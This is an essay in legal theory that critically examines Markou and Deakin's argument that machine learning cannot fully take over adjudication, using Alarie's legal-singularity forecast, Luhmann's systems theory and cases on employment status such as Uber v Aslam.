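# Markou and Deakin's "Ex Machina Lex" and the limits of legal computability

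## The legal singularity and what it means to call law computable

*Ex Machina Lex* (2019), by Christopher Markou and Simon Deakin, is a work of legal theory about how far computers can take over legal reasoning. Markou and Deakin hold that a machine could carry out many parts of legal reasoning, but they deny that machine learning, the family of statistical methods behind most current AI, can take over the whole. Their main concern is adjudication, in which a court or tribunal with authority to bind the parties decides a dispute, normally with reasons. They give two grounds in the abstract. Lawyers and courts create and revise the categories they apply, and legal rules do not settle in advance how they apply to every new situation. Markou and Deakin argue against the "legal singularity", a future in which data and computation have removed almost all uncertainty about what the law requires.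 They describe the complete legal system it promises as a mirage, and they fear that pursuing it will waste resources and compromise the legal system's autonomy.

Markou and Deakin both worked at Cambridge when the paper came out, and Markou now teaches law at Nottingham. They dated a first version 21 June 2019 and posted it three days later. On 13 December, Markou hosted *Lex Ex Machina* (Jesus College, Cambridge, 2019), a workshop on whether law is computable. Hart Publishing published *Ex Machina Lex* (2020) in November 2020 in *Is Law Computable?*, a collection the two edited. Their introduction, *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity* (Deakin and Markou, 2020), gives the history behind the argument and their reading of their opponent. It describes the collected papers as first presented at the workshop, though this one had been public for half a year before the workshop.

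### Predicting a case from past cases

Machine learning fits a statistical model to past examples and uses it to produce outputs for new ones. An algorithm compares the model's output for each example with the known answer and adjusts the model's numbers to reduce the error, so nobody writes down the rule that links inputs to outputs. In case prediction, the examples are decided disputes, each entered as answers to a fixed list of questions about its facts, together with the result.

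The makers of such a model test it on cases they kept out of its training. Blue J's *Using Machine Learning to Predict Tax Outcomes* (2018), by the company's chief executive, Benjamin Alarie, illustrates this with 1,000 imaginary cases, 700 for training the model and 300 for testing it. His example is whether money paid into a business was a loan or an investment. US courts weigh up to 16 factors, none of them decisive, and lawyers have more than 250 cases from fifty years to compare.

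A second example is the "economic substance" doctrine, under which US tax law ignores a transaction that has no real purpose or effect beyond saving tax. In an article on the doctrine, Alarie describes how his team chose the factors that leading cases mention most, added many from the tax authority's guidance, and fed hundreds of decisions into a model. The model outputs yes or no with a confidence level. In one case, a taxpayer leased stamp-printing masters supposedly worth over $280,000. The masters brought in $14 in two years, and the taxpayer claimed nearly $50,000 in losses and credits. The model's answer matched the court's, that the deal had no economic substance, with 92 percent confidence. When Alarie changed one fact so that the scheme had a genuine prospect of profit, the answer stayed the same but confidence fell to 77 percent.

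### Alarie's forecast and the programme of 2023

Alarie, who is also a professor of tax law at the University of Toronto, says he coined the term "legal singularity" in an April 2016 article called *The Path of the Law: Towards Legal Singularity*. In the passages that Deakin and Markou quote, he bases his forecast on two trends. People will measure far more of what happens in the world ("more data"), and new methods will find patterns in those measurements more accurately ("better inference"). Eventually, he predicts, people will rarely dispute how the law applies to agreed facts. They may still dispute the facts themselves, but once a court has found them, the facts "will map on to clear legal consequences".

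Alarie calls law in this condition "functionally complete", meaning that it gives a clear answer to practically every question once the facts are known. Two companies could still dispute whether they had a side agreement, but once that was settled, they wouldn't need a judge to tell them whether their deal had economic substance.

Aidid and Alarie (2023) turned the forecast into a programme in their book *The Legal Singularity*. Markou (2026) reconstructs it in a later critique, *Engineered Autopoiesis*. Aidid and Alarie regard legal uncertainty as a primary source of injustice because it lets powerful people exploit unclear rules, makes legal advice unaffordable for ordinary people, and makes results depend more on wealth than on merit. They therefore expect that removing it would make law fairer as well as faster. Predictive systems would answer legal questions in real time, so people could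 know where they stand before they act. In their slides, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Make Law Radically Better*, they define the singularity as a state in which technology "facilitates the ongoing functional completeness of the law". The word "ongoing" means that they are not proposing to freeze the law on a given day.

Markou accepts most of the criticism of legal systems. He writes that they are expensive, slow and unevenly accessible, and that these are real harms, but he disputes the proposed remedy.

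### What the 90 percent measures

Aidid and Alarie's main example of the remedy's feasibility is the economic substance doctrine, where Markou reports that their models are more than 90 percent accurate. Alarie (2023), in *The Rise of the Robotic Tax Analyst*, gives the same figure for Blue J's predictions in general.

The 90 percent figure measures how often a model picks the same side as the court, given the facts. Alarie acknowledges that the models work from assumed facts. Somebody must first establish what happened and decide which factors belong on the list. The figure also needs a baseline. If courts had rejected 80 percent of the transactions that came before them, a program that always answered "no economic substance" would be right 80 percent of the time without having learned anything. Neither Markou nor Alarie compares the 90 percent with the actual share of transactions that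 courts rejected.

Alarie's column also contains a public track record. Blue J published ten analyses of tax disputes in 2022 and made an explicit prediction in eight. Six proved right and two were still pending. That is a good score, but six results is a small sample, and the team chose disputes that suited the method. When it declined to predict, it was usually because the facts were unclear. In at least half of the ten disputes, the Tax Court had already ruled before the analysis appeared, which left at most an appeal to predict.

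The 90 percent figure could still be right, and it would be surprising if a model trained on hundreds of tax decisions did badly at this task. But the figure describes one stage of a lawsuit, after the facts are established, and it comes from a company with a product to sell. It also applies to an older kind of system. Blue J's growth since then has come with large language models, according to U of T Magazine's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Lawyer*.

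### Does the idea need a superintelligence?

Deakin and Markou describe Alarie's legal singularity in two conflicting ways. Early in the introduction they note that it does not require artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can perform any intelligent action a human can. Thirteen pages later they derive it from the technological singularity of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In this second description, machines design ever more capable machines until an "intelligence explosion" produces a "superintelligence" beyond human control, and the law becomes functionally complete only after that. Markou's notice for the University of Cambridge workshop *Lex Ex Machina* is closer to the second description, since he defines the legal singularity as the point where AI vastly exceeds human judges and lawyers.

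Alarie's words support the earlier description. He names more data and better inference, and says he is uncertain what the law will require of machines. The editors' footnote to the word "superintelligence" cites a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, not Alarie. The closest remark they quote from Alarie is that the legal system will be "beyond the complete understanding of any person", which can be true of a national tax code without any superintelligence. The name "legal singularity" does invite confusion with the technological singularity, but Aidid and Alarie discuss the two under separate headings in their first chapter.

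The editors overstate the idea again in their summary of *Ex Machina Lex*, where they write that the legal singularity presumes "the elimination of all legal uncertainty". Alarie wrote that disputes about the law would be rare, and a 2023 article in Tax Notes defines the singularity as resolving "nearly all types" of legal uncertainty.

This weakens the introduction somewhat but does little damage to the chapter's argument, because in their abstract Markou and Deakin aim at functional completeness and leave superintelligence out. It does make their task harder, because they have to show what would be missing from a system that is merely very good at telling people how their cases would come out, rather than just doubt that a superintelligent machine will ever exist.

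### From Leibniz to expert systems

In the introduction, Deakin and Markou present the legal singularity as the latest form of an old hope. The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wanted a symbolic language in which prime numbers stood for basic concepts, so that people in a dispute could say "Let us calculate" and see who was right. He tried his axiomatic method on Roman law in 1669. Two centuries later, Christopher Columbus Langdell, dean of Harvard Law School, taught law as a science whose principles scholars could extract from reported cases. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a lecturer at Harvard, answered in 1881 that "The life of the law has not been logic: it has been experience." In an 1897 article, *The Path of the Law*, he proposed looking at law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about avoiding jail and damages. For such a person, law is a prediction of what the courts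 will do.

The hope of reducing law to rules returned in the 1970s and 1980s with legal expert systems. Programmers translated legislation into formal conditionals, asked legal experts to explain them, and wrote software to draw conclusions from them. The results were middling, because formal conditionals capture badly what the philosopher H.L.A. Hart called the open texture of legal terms, and because much of what lawyers know is tacit, so the programmers could not write it all down.

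Deakin and Markou write that legal technology still rests on a "Leibnizian-Langdellian assumption", that law has a purified essence which mathematics can capture. But Alarie took the title of his 2016 article from Holmes, and Aidid and Alarie put Holmes's definition of law as prophecy on their slides. A model that learns from outcomes does not need axioms. Deakin and Markou concede this when they note that the newer systems do not try to formalise human expertise exhaustively. The failure of expert systems is therefore weak evidence against case prediction. Leibniz's hope survives in a different part of the programme, the promise of functional completeness. Holmes does not support that promise because, according to Deakin and Markou, he thought law was too indeterminate to always yield a right answer.

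### Three meanings of "computable"

The question of whether law is computable may be about Turing machines, forecasting, or judging. The introduction sometimes shifts between these meanings, which is easy to do.

In the sense that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, a yes-or-no question is computable, or "decidable", if some fixed procedure gives the correct answer for every possible input in finitely many steps. Some precise questions are not computable. For example, no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. To prove a similar result about law, one would have to specify the possible inputs and the correct answers exactly, and then show that no procedure always gives the correct answer. Markou and Deakin offer no such proof in the abstract or the introduction, and they do not seem to want one. In the abstract they grant that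 many aspects of legal reasoning "have algorithmic features", and in the introduction they write that the limits of computation do not make legal problems "necessarily non-computable".

Markou and Deakin use technical terms loosely. They attribute to legal technologists the assumption that law is "Turing Complete" and that legal problems are decidable. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation, but some questions about such systems are undecidable, so the two parts of the assumption are in tension. Markou and Deakin also worry that binary code forces every legal problem into binary logic, but bits can encode a probability, such as Alarie's 92 percent, as easily as a verdict. Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar with a chapter in the same book, concludes that law is not computable because it could be computed in various ways. In Turing's sense, one way would be enough to make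 it computable. As the editors summarise it, her main point is that the choice among these versions belongs to the people and the courts, not to software developers.

Whether anyone can forecast legal outcomes is an empirical question, and the answer will vary with the field of law and the past cases available. Deakin and Markou accept that some systems have already "outperformed" legal experts, but they play this down by describing the forecasts as based on superficial criteria such as a judge's political affiliation. That is unfair to Alarie, whose models use factors that courts cite. In Bloomberg Government's *Keep Judges and Lawyers Out of Legal Predictions, Tech CEO Says*, he argues that the legal system should work the same for everybody, whichever judge they get.

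The claim that a machine could do what a judge does goes much further than the claim that it could predict rulings. A clerk who has spent years with a judge may foresee nearly every ruling and still have no power to make one. Eugene Volokh, an American legal scholar whom the editors quote at length, thinks a machine could do the judge's job. He argues that if a system reliably produces opinions "that we view as sound", we should accept it, however it arrives at them. Deakin and Markou side with Hildebrandt, who warns against mistaking "the mathematical simulation of legal judgment for legal judgment itself". In her view, a judgment depends on people being able to contest any particular interpretation of the law, and a simulation can produce the same result without that. *Ex Machina Lex* addresses this dispute, to which the 90 percent figure is least relevant. Markou and Deakin base their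 argument on the sociology of law, in particular a theory of law as an evolving system.

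## Law as a system that evolves and makes its own categories

### Luhmann's theory of law

Markou and Deakin took their theory from Niklas Luhmann, a German sociologist who divided modern society into systems such as law, politics, the economy and science. In his account these systems consist of communications rather than people. Pleadings, judgments, statutes and contracts make up the legal system, and they all depend on one distinction, between legal and illegal, which Luhmann called the system's code.

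The code is too abstract to decide a case. To work out whether an act is legal or illegal, lawyers need doctrines, rules, procedures and standards of evidence, which Luhmann called "programmes". In *Engineered Autopoiesis*, Markou stresses that legal communication produces these programmes too: judges revise doctrines while deciding cases, and legislators draft statutes using words whose meaning comes from earlier judgments.

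A communication counts as legal only if it connects to other legal communications. A magistrate who finds that a company broke the law can make it pay, while a newspaper making the same claim cannot, however well argued, because a statute gave the magistrate that power and earlier decisions fixed what the charge means. Luhmann called this operational closure, and it is central to his idea of autopoiesis, a word he borrowed from biology for a system that produces its own elements. Courts can still use outside facts, but they must handle them in legal terms. A chemist's report on a contaminated drink can win a lawsuit only after the court has admitted it as evidence and decided that the contamination amounts to negligence.

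Luhmann also distinguished expectations that should be revised when they are disappointed from those that need not be. A forecaster who expects sun and gets rain should revise the forecast, but someone who expects people not to steal has no reason to revise the rule against theft when their bicycle is stolen. Courts keep such rules when people break them, but they also change rules over time through appeals and later cases. Markou argues that they need slow procedures to do both. In his 2018 Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Law and Artificial Intelligence*, he had already argued that the law's "lag" behind technology helps to keep the legal system autonomous.

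### Reflexivity and the incompleteness of rules

Reflexivity, Markou and Deakin's first ground, means that a legal decision can change what later counts as correct, because courts revise the categories they apply. Samuel (2023), in *Is Legal Knowledge Regressing (Thanks to AI)?*, a review of the 2020 book for the journal Amicus Curiae, gives a good example from Roman law. The jurists concluded that a town ought to be able to sue anyone who walked off with public property. Once a town could sue, it had become a legal person, though nobody had set out to create one. (Jennifer Cobbe, who also has a chapter in the book, uses "reflexivity" differently. As Deakin and Markou summarise her, she means that law shapes the society it reflects.)

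Their second ground is incompleteness, the gap between a rule and the new cases it has to cover. Samuel also gives an example of this, though for another purpose. A Roman statute, the lex Aquilia, made anyone who unlawfully killed another person's slave liable to the owner. Suppose one man mortally wounds a slave, and before the slave dies a second man strikes a blow that kills him at once. Ulpian thought the first man had only wounded the slave. Julian held both men liable for killing, partly because wrongs ought not to go unpunished. Both jurists had the same facts and statute, and measuring the wounds further would not have settled what "kill" meant.

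Deakin and Markou, summarising another chapter, note that open-ended clauses such as "reasonableness" let the law adapt because they are incomplete. In their own discussion, they add that such clauses work together with narrower concepts and the facts of individual disputes. For example, a judge who decides that a three-week delay was unreasonable applies the clause and also makes it slightly more definite.

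### The argument in steps

Put together from the chapter and the authors' 2022 article, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Courts create and revise legal categories in the course of applying them.
2. No rule settles in advance how it applies to every new situation.
3. Some disputes therefore have no settled answer until a court extends or revises a category.
4. Machine learning reproduces patterns in answers that courts have already given, and cannot extend a category to new facts as a court does.
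5. So machine learning cannot take over the whole of adjudication, and the law cannot become functionally complete.

The first two premises are hard to deny. The third is fairly safe if "settled" means settled by lawyers and courts. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought even hard cases have right answers, but he did not think anyone could look them up.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. The conclusion about functional completeness also requires a premise missing from the list, that unsettled questions keep arising at a fair rate. Alarie expects disputes about the law to become rare, and he could accept that every rule has gaps if litigants rarely encountered them.

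The chapter's closing pages do little to support the fourth premise. Markou and Deakin write that machine learning, to replicate legal reasoning, requires "the translation of the linguistic categories used by the law into mathematical functions", and they conclude that algorithms cannot completely capture juridical forms. Samuel finds the chapter insightful but calls this "a particularly weak conclusion that simply begs questions". He is right, because every language model translates words into numbers, and Markou and Deakin needed to argue that the translation loses something that matters to a court.

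### Where the correct answers come from

A better argument concerns the ground truth, the correct answers that machine-learning researchers use to train and test a model. If a program reads scans for tumours, a biopsy can show whether it was right, whatever the radiologists thought. There is no such independent test of whether a payment was a loan or an investment. The only label available is a court's decision, which the court reached using the same categories that the model is supposed to learn. Markou restates this in 2026 as one of the chapter's main points, that legal communication itself produces the ground truth for legal classification.

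A case-prediction model cannot distinguish a mistaken decision from a sound one. If a trial judge misreads a doctrine and the loser can't afford to appeal, the mistake goes into the training data as a correct answer, and the model's accuracy score rises when its prediction matches the mistake. A lawyer can still say that the court got it wrong, and may persuade the next court.

But the argument doesn't show that a machine cannot learn law. English grammar also has no standard outside the practice of English speakers, and language models have learned it very well from that practice alone. Ground truth can be just as learnable when people create it. The point about labels limits what "90 percent accurate" can mean, but it gives the fourth premise little support.

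### Variation, selection and retention

Markou and Deakin describe legal change as evolution in three steps. Disputes bring new facts and arguments (variation), courts choose among them (selection), and precedent preserves the choice (retention). *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a Scottish case decided by the House of Lords, illustrates all three.

In 1928 May Donoghue drank ginger beer in a café in Paisley and, by her account, found a decomposed snail in the bottle. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with the café, and she sued the manufacturer. Her chances were poor, as Scottish judges rejected similar claims over mice in ginger beer in 1929. Her lawyers argued that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to whoever finally drinks the product. Samuel uses the case to show that the same facts can be described in several ways. The case could be about a bottle of ginger beer, a consumable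 item, a product or a negligent act. The lawyers' choice of description matters because a wider one applies to more later cases.

In 1932 the House of Lords accepted, by three votes to two, May Donoghue's argument that a drinks manufacturer owed a duty of care to the people who drank its products. Within a few years the Privy Council, hearing an appeal from Australia, extended the rule to clothes in the case of a man whose woollen underwear had given him dermatitis. Precedent preserves a decision in words, which later judges can narrow, distinguish or extend.

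The Lords decided the case on assumed facts, and nobody ever proved that there was a snail. The dispute was entirely about the law, a kind of dispute Alarie expects to become rare. Any sensible lawyer, or anyone who had trained a model on the earlier decisions, would have had good reason to expect Donoghue to lose. Better data on the five Lords might have helped to forecast the vote, but it would not have supplied the reasoning that later courts adopted.

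The example also shows where the comparison with evolution is inexact. Mutations occur regardless of whether they will be useful, but Donoghue's lawyers chose their argument because they hoped it would win, and the majority judges considered how their rule would affect later cases.

### Backpropagation and "forward-propagation"

In *Evolutionary Interpretation*, Deakin and Markou (2022) extend the comparison to machine learning. They describe evolution as a "blind or mindless" process in which a system and its environment adjust to each other. They see legal reasoning as one step in fitting law to society, and they call machine learning that corrects errors by backpropagation "a version of the same process".

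Backpropagation is a method for training neural networks. Starting from the error in an output, the program works backwards through the network's layers to find how much a small change in each parameter, or weight, would raise or lower the error. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

On Markou's account, appeals and repeated litigation do something similar for law, since higher courts look back at earlier decisions and correct the errors.

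An appeal resembles backpropagation, but only to a limited extent. A programmer supplies the correct answer before the network's error is measured, whereas the House of Lords decided what the correct answer was as it corrected the court below. Markou and Deakin's point about ground truth therefore counts against treating a single appeal as backpropagation. The comparison works better over decades, because a rule that fits society badly keeps producing lawsuits and lobbying until judges or legislators change it. In that sense, there is an error outside the law to reduce. Markou and Deakin think machine learning may help scholars understand long-run legal change, which they distinguish from predicting individual cases.

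In individual cases, they argue, a court that faces new facts relies on "the generative power of natural language" to extrapolate from existing precedents, as the Privy Council did when it applied a precedent about ginger beer to underwear. They think machine learning is "unlikely" to capture this forward-looking reasoning well. Markou's 2026 paper calls it "forward-propagation", meaning the extension of a legal concept to facts that nobody had in mind when courts formed it. The name is unfortunate because in computer science, forward propagation means computing a network's output from its input, which a trained network does every time anyone uses it. A programmer who read that machine learning cannot do forward-propagation would think the claim plainly false.

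### The "same building blocks"

Markou reports that Aidid and Alarie answered the chapter in their 2023 book. They group Markou and Deakin with critics who, in their view, believe that law has an "unquantifiable essence" that cannot be computed. They reply that a computer uses "the same building blocks" as lawyers always have, established rules and facts, and differs only in working faster and in finer detail. They also object to describing legal reasoning as experimentation, because litigants have their life, liberty or property at stake.

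Markou answers that the chapter's argument concerns the operations by which lawyers and courts connect rules to facts, stabilise the results and revise the rules in the process. It never relied on a hidden essence. Two systems can start from the same rules and facts and do different things with them, so he calls the reply about building blocks a non sequitur.

Markou has the better of this exchange. The word "established" excludes the cases in dispute. Donoghue had no established rule to rely on, and Ulpian and Julian disagreed about the meaning of theirs. Aidid and Alarie's reply works for the many disputes in which lawyers agree on the rule, but nobody had denied that computers could help there. Their reading is still understandable, because the chapter ends with the claim that algorithms cannot completely capture juridical forms.

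Markou's answer creates a difficulty, though. If a communication is legal because it connects to other legal communications, nothing in Luhmann's theory requires a human author. If a statute gave a program's written decisions the force of judgments, losing parties could appeal, and later courts cited and distinguished those decisions, the decisions would connect to other legal communications much as a magistrate's do. Markou grants that automated outputs need not be legally invalid, and he defines a "jurist" by function rather than occupation. In the 2018 thesis he even called AI "an autopoietic technology". If it is, autopoiesis alone cannot distinguish courts from machines. His argument is strong against a fixed model that outputs yes or no with a confidence level, but weaker against a system that gives reasons and takes part in legal argument.

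### Does AI research treat law as a set of rules?

Aidid and Alarie's "established rules" resemble a view of law that Samuel criticises. He argues that research on AI and law rests on an old and discredited picture in which legal knowledge consists of rules, and legal reasoning consists of deductions from them. His main example is Richard Susskind, an early specialist in the field, who wrote in 1987 that rules do and should play a central role. Samuel contrasts this with the Roman jurist Paul's view that the rule arises from the law, not the law from the rule. He also cites work on expert systems in other professions, which found that experts recognise thousands of special cases but fall back on what they learned as beginners when asked for their rules.

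Samuel also expects that translating law into code will change the law, even if nobody notices. He cites the seventeenth-century French jurist Jean Domat, who rearranged the untidy mass of Roman law into ordered principles. Students found the result far easier to learn, but they were learning Domat's law rather than that of the Roman jurists.

This is a good criticism of expert systems and of the hope for a complete legal code, but it misses much of the research it is aimed at. Samuel attributes deduction from rules to "the original machine-learning projects", but expert systems used that method, and machine learning largely replaced them. Since the 1980s researchers have also built programs that compare cases by the factors favouring each side. These programs can cite a precedent, distinguish it, or argue that a stronger case deserves the same result. More recently, the computer scientists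 Li, Feng and Ng plainly do not treat law as a list of rules. In *System L*, they start from the view that legal reasoning is "intrinsically normative" and involves policy and social values as well as logic, though they only propose a design and do not show that a machine can reason this way.

### Language models and new facts

Cambridge's repository received the accepted text of the 2022 article *Evolutionary Interpretation* on 14 December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The date matters because Deakin and Markou trace the ability that, in their view, machine learning lacks to the generative power of natural language, and language models are machine learning systems that generate natural language. If asked whether a duty owed to someone who drinks ginger beer extends to someone who wears underwear, a current model will argue for either side, cite precedents and suggest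 where the line might fall.

The chapter, written earlier still, has a similar problem. To contrast humans with machines, Markou and Deakin cite research in which seven-month-old infants learned language rules from a few examples in under two minutes. Language models can now pick up a new pattern from a few examples in a prompt, although they need far more text in training than any child hears.

Samuel asks how a program could accommodate both the Roman jurists Ulpian, who saw two separate events, and Julian, who saw one. He suggests that it would take a college of robot judges with different outlooks, which would defeat the purpose of having a single correct answer. One language model can now write both opinions, which weakens his doubt about the machine. His doubt about the single correct answer holds up better, because somebody still has to choose between the opinions.

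Writing a good argument is harder than writing just any argument, and it is difficult to test whether a model can do it. Asking a model to decide *Donoghue* would prove nothing, because its training text is full of the judgment and later cases based on it. A fair test would use questions that no court had settled when the training data ended. Experienced judges would compare the model's opinions with those of human lawyers without knowing which were which. They would have to assess whether the reasoning was sound, which is the standard Volokh proposed. Counting how often the model picked the winning side would not be enough, since by the third premise there was no settled answer to find.

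Markou seems undecided about how such a test would come out. Early in the 2026 paper he writes that machine learning "cannot capture" forward-propagation, which is stronger than the "unlikely" of 2022, and that the gap is "not a technical lag". In the conclusion he accepts that the reply that computers will do tomorrow what they cannot do today is "probably right in some form". The concession is sounder. The fourth premise is too strong as a claim about what machines can write. A narrower version would survive, in which a machine may propose extending a category but the extension becomes law only when a body with authority adopts it.

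## The test case of employees and independent contractors

Markou and Deakin illustrate their argument with work classification, the legal decision about whether someone is an employee, an independent contractor or something in between. An independent contractor runs their own business, like a plumber with their own customers. Employees have rights to a minimum wage, paid leave, limits on working hours and collective bargaining, while contractors have whatever their contracts provide. The two are also taxed differently.

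In the book's introduction, Deakin and Markou write that the question of whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor is "high on the agenda" of people who want a computational approach to law. The question suits that approach because it comes up constantly, it usually has two possible answers, and judges have examined similar facts in many decisions. It has the same form as Alarie's question of whether something is a loan or an investment. Markou and Deakin picked an example that suits their opponents, which makes it a fairer test than a major constitutional case.

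### The legal tests

Davidov (2024) explains in *Using AI to Mitigate the Employee Misclassification Problem* that legislators have mostly avoided rigid definitions of "employee", and that courts have developed tests that weigh several factors together. For English income tax, the factors include how far the hirer controls the work, whether the worker must do it in person, and whether the worker bears any financial risk. Myer notes in *Get on the Scene Like a Tax Machine* that these factors carry no fixed weights. American federal courts use a similar list. Vacca (2020) writes in *Uncertainty in Employee Status Across Federal Law* that this list rests on Supreme Court decisions from 1968 to 2003, and that the Court has never said which factors matter most.

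English judges have warned against treating such a list as a checklist. *Hall v Lorimer* (1992) concerned a freelance vision mixer who took short jobs from many television companies. Mr Justice Mummery wrote that the aim was "to paint a picture from the accumulation of detail" and then stand back from it. Samuel quotes the passage and asks whether mathematics can capture this use of the imagination.

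Mummery's warning is a good argument against adding up points on a form, but a weaker one against machine learning. He observed that a detail can matter more in one situation than in another, and a model with enough cases can learn that. Owning tools is weak evidence that a carpenter is an independent contractor, since employed carpenters often own theirs, but buying a lorry is stronger evidence that a driver is one. The harder problem is that two judges can evaluate the same details differently without either making a mistake that a higher court would correct. A model trained on both judges' decisions may learn an average of their approaches that neither judge used.

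HMRC, the UK tax authority, already uses a simpler kind of automation, an online tool called "Check employment status for tax" that asks multiple-choice questions about the job. Tax advisers have complained that the tool assumes one disputed condition of employment is met, namely that the employer has some obligation to provide work and the worker some obligation to do it. Whether or not HMRC is right about the law, someone answering the questions would not learn that HMRC, which also collects the tax, had taken a position.

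### An old distinction with changing uses

In their summary of "Ex Machina Lex", Deakin and Markou call the distinction between employees and contractors "historically contingent", meaning that economic and political events shaped it and could have shaped it differently. They argue that automating the classification of workers would conceal the political choices in it.

*The Law-Technology Cycle and the Future of Work*, an earlier paper by Deakin and Markou (2018), covers some of the history. The Elizabethan Statute of Artificers made it a crime to carry on a trade without having served a seven-year apprenticeship. In *Hobbs v Young* (1689), a merchant faced prosecution for hiring clothmakers to produce goods for export. Most of the judges held that the merchant was himself carrying on the trade, because he supplied the materials and tools, paid the wages and stood to "run the loss and hazard".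 A dissenting judge thought repealing the statute would be for the common good, and Parliament repealed it in the early nineteenth century.

The judges of 1689 asked who supplied the tools and who bore the risk, as a modern tribunal would, but they asked in order to protect the guilds. Their answer exposed the merchant to a fine without giving the clothmakers any rights. A dataset that covered both periods would therefore mix answers to different questions. Deakin and Shuku (2026) have since applied machine learning and language processing to poor-law texts from 1691 to 1834, following the historical use of machine learning that Markou and Deakin suggested in 2022.

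But contingency alone proves little, because speed limits are contingent too and cameras enforce them well. Markou and Deakin's argument also requires that courts still make choices when they apply the category, and a comparison of the US and the UK supports this. Vacca reports that the American decisions rejected a "purposive" approach, in which judges ask what a statute is for, because the Supreme Court wanted more predictable results. In 2021 the UK's highest court chose the purposive approach. Neither court could have settled which approach to use from the facts about any particular worker.

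### Uber v Aslam

The British case came after Markou and Deakin's chapter, so it is an illustration and not evidence they relied on. Yaseen Aslam, James Farrar and other drivers claimed the minimum wage and paid leave from Uber, which replied that they worked for themselves. Under Uber's written agreements, as Stock (2021) summarises them, drivers contracted directly with passengers, one Uber company supplied the technology and collected payment as the driver's agent, and another only took the bookings.

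In *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court unanimously found for the drivers. According to the court's summary, it held that it is "wrong in principle" to start from the written agreement. Judges should start from the purpose of the legislation, which is to protect people who have little or no say over their pay and conditions because they depend on an organisation that controls their work. If written contracts were conclusive, according to a post on the UK Labour Law Blog (2021), employers could use their stronger bargaining position to take away the rights that Parliament had created to offset it. The judges therefore looked at how the work ran in practice. Uber set the fares, dictated the terms, penalised drivers who turned down too many trips and used passenger ratings to manage its drivers.

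A forecaster could have predicted that the Supreme Court would find for the Uber drivers in 2021. A tribunal and two appeal courts had already done so, and in a 2011 case about car valeters the Supreme Court had refused to take written terms at face value. The 2021 judgment mattered because it changed the reasoning. Lawyers had disagreed about what the 2011 decision required, but lower courts now had to start from the purpose of the legislation rather than the written contract. This change, which would barely show in a record of wins and losses, is reflexivity in Markou and Deakin's sense.

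In their 2018 paper, Deakin and Markou expected "push-back" against companies that arrange their business to avoid regulation. They also described companies lobbying for exemptions from laws that made new business models costly. Britain followed the first pattern and California the second. The choice in California was plainly political: Uber and other companies paid for a ballot measure that treated app-based drivers as contractors, and voters passed it in November 2020.

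The London drivers won the status of "worker", a category between employee and independent contractor in UK employment legislation. It carries the minimum wage and paid leave but not, for example, protection against unfair dismissal. Income tax has no such category, so the same driver can be a worker before a tribunal and self-employed on a tax return. A program built to choose between "employee" and "contractor" cannot classify that driver correctly. Programmers can add a third label, but judges who decided cases before the category existed did not consider whether it applied, so somebody would have to reread those cases and guess which ones fit it.

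Parliament created the category, so the judges in *Uber* did not invent a new answer. Deakin and Markou themselves wrote in 2018 that legal systems tend to express any innovation in familiar forms. Courts are backward-looking too, so the contrast with machine learning is less sharp than the chapter's argument requires.

### One ruling against two hundred cases

An invented example shows why a new ruling is awkward for a model that learns from outcomes. Suppose a program has 200 past cases in which the contract contained a term denying employment, and courts found self-employment in 180 of them. Its simplest estimate for the next such case is:

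180 ÷ 200 = 90 percent

Then the highest court finds for a worker and holds that the term does not decide the matter. The program adds the case to its data:

180 ÷ 201 = 89.6 percent

The estimate has hardly changed, although the ruling may bind every later court. It would take 160 such rulings to bring the estimate down to 50 percent. In his 2026 paper, Markou quotes Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, on this difference. A new precedent can supersede old ones, but in machine learning "fresh data adds to, but does not overrule the model globally".

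Designers could respond by giving more weight to higher courts. Counting the new ruling as 160 ordinary cases would drop the estimate to 50 percent at once, but the ruling does not support that figure, because it only removed one reason for finding self-employment. Suppose that 120 of the 180 contractors had their own customers and staff and would have counted as self-employed whatever the contract said, while judges decided the other 60 because of the term. If all 60 would now go the other way, the right estimate is 120 out of 201, or about 60 percent. To get that number, someone has to read the 180 judgments and work out which depended on the term, because the outcomes alone do not show this.

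A language model could now do much of that reading. *Automatic Information Extraction From Employment Tribunal Judgements Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes such work on UK employment tribunal decisions, which have been online only since February 2017. A language model can also take the new ruling in its input and apply it to the next case without retraining.

An older line of research avoids the counting problem. Janeček and Sartor (2026), in *Legal interpretation and AI*, describe systems that represent the arguments for and against an interpretation, and how those arguments interact, to assess which claims are acceptable. In such a system, a binding ruling can defeat an argument however often that argument succeeded before. Binns's point therefore applies to models that match facts to outcomes, such as those behind Alarie's 90 percent figure, but not to every way computers can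 handle precedent.

The scope of a ruling can still be unclear. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that riders for the delivery company Deliveroo were not in an employment relationship for the purposes of trade union rights, largely because they were free to send a substitute. Before that decision, a human or machine that had read *Uber* could have argued the case either way.

### Human classification and its record

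So far the comparison has been between a program and a court, but most workers never go to court. The employer writes the contract, and the status it gives the worker stands unless the worker sues. Davidov calls this the "default legal status" and argues that unclear tests, the difficulty of enforcing rights, and workers' weaker bargaining power together let employers choose it.

Misclassification appears to be common. Davidov cites a 2015 European survey of about 36,000 workers, which suggested that 32 percent of self-employed people without staff were misclassified and another 15 percent were doubtful cases. The researchers looked at whether people had only one client and whether they could hire staff or make important decisions, which is a cruder test than any court uses. For the UK, the misclassified and doubtful groups together came to 56 percent, while the charity Citizens Advice put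 misclassification alone at 10.4 percent, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Markou says that Aidid and Alarie use studies of misclassification in US federal courts to argue that the legal reasoning their critics defend produces predictable injustices, particularly for women and people of colour. Alexander's *Misclassification and Antidiscrimination* (2017) found that both groups are overrepresented in the occupations where the risk of misclassification is highest. Most federal discrimination statutes do not cover contractors, so a misclassified worker has to establish employee status before a court will hear the discrimination complaint. That is a serious injustice, but the finding about occupations is primarily evidence against employers.

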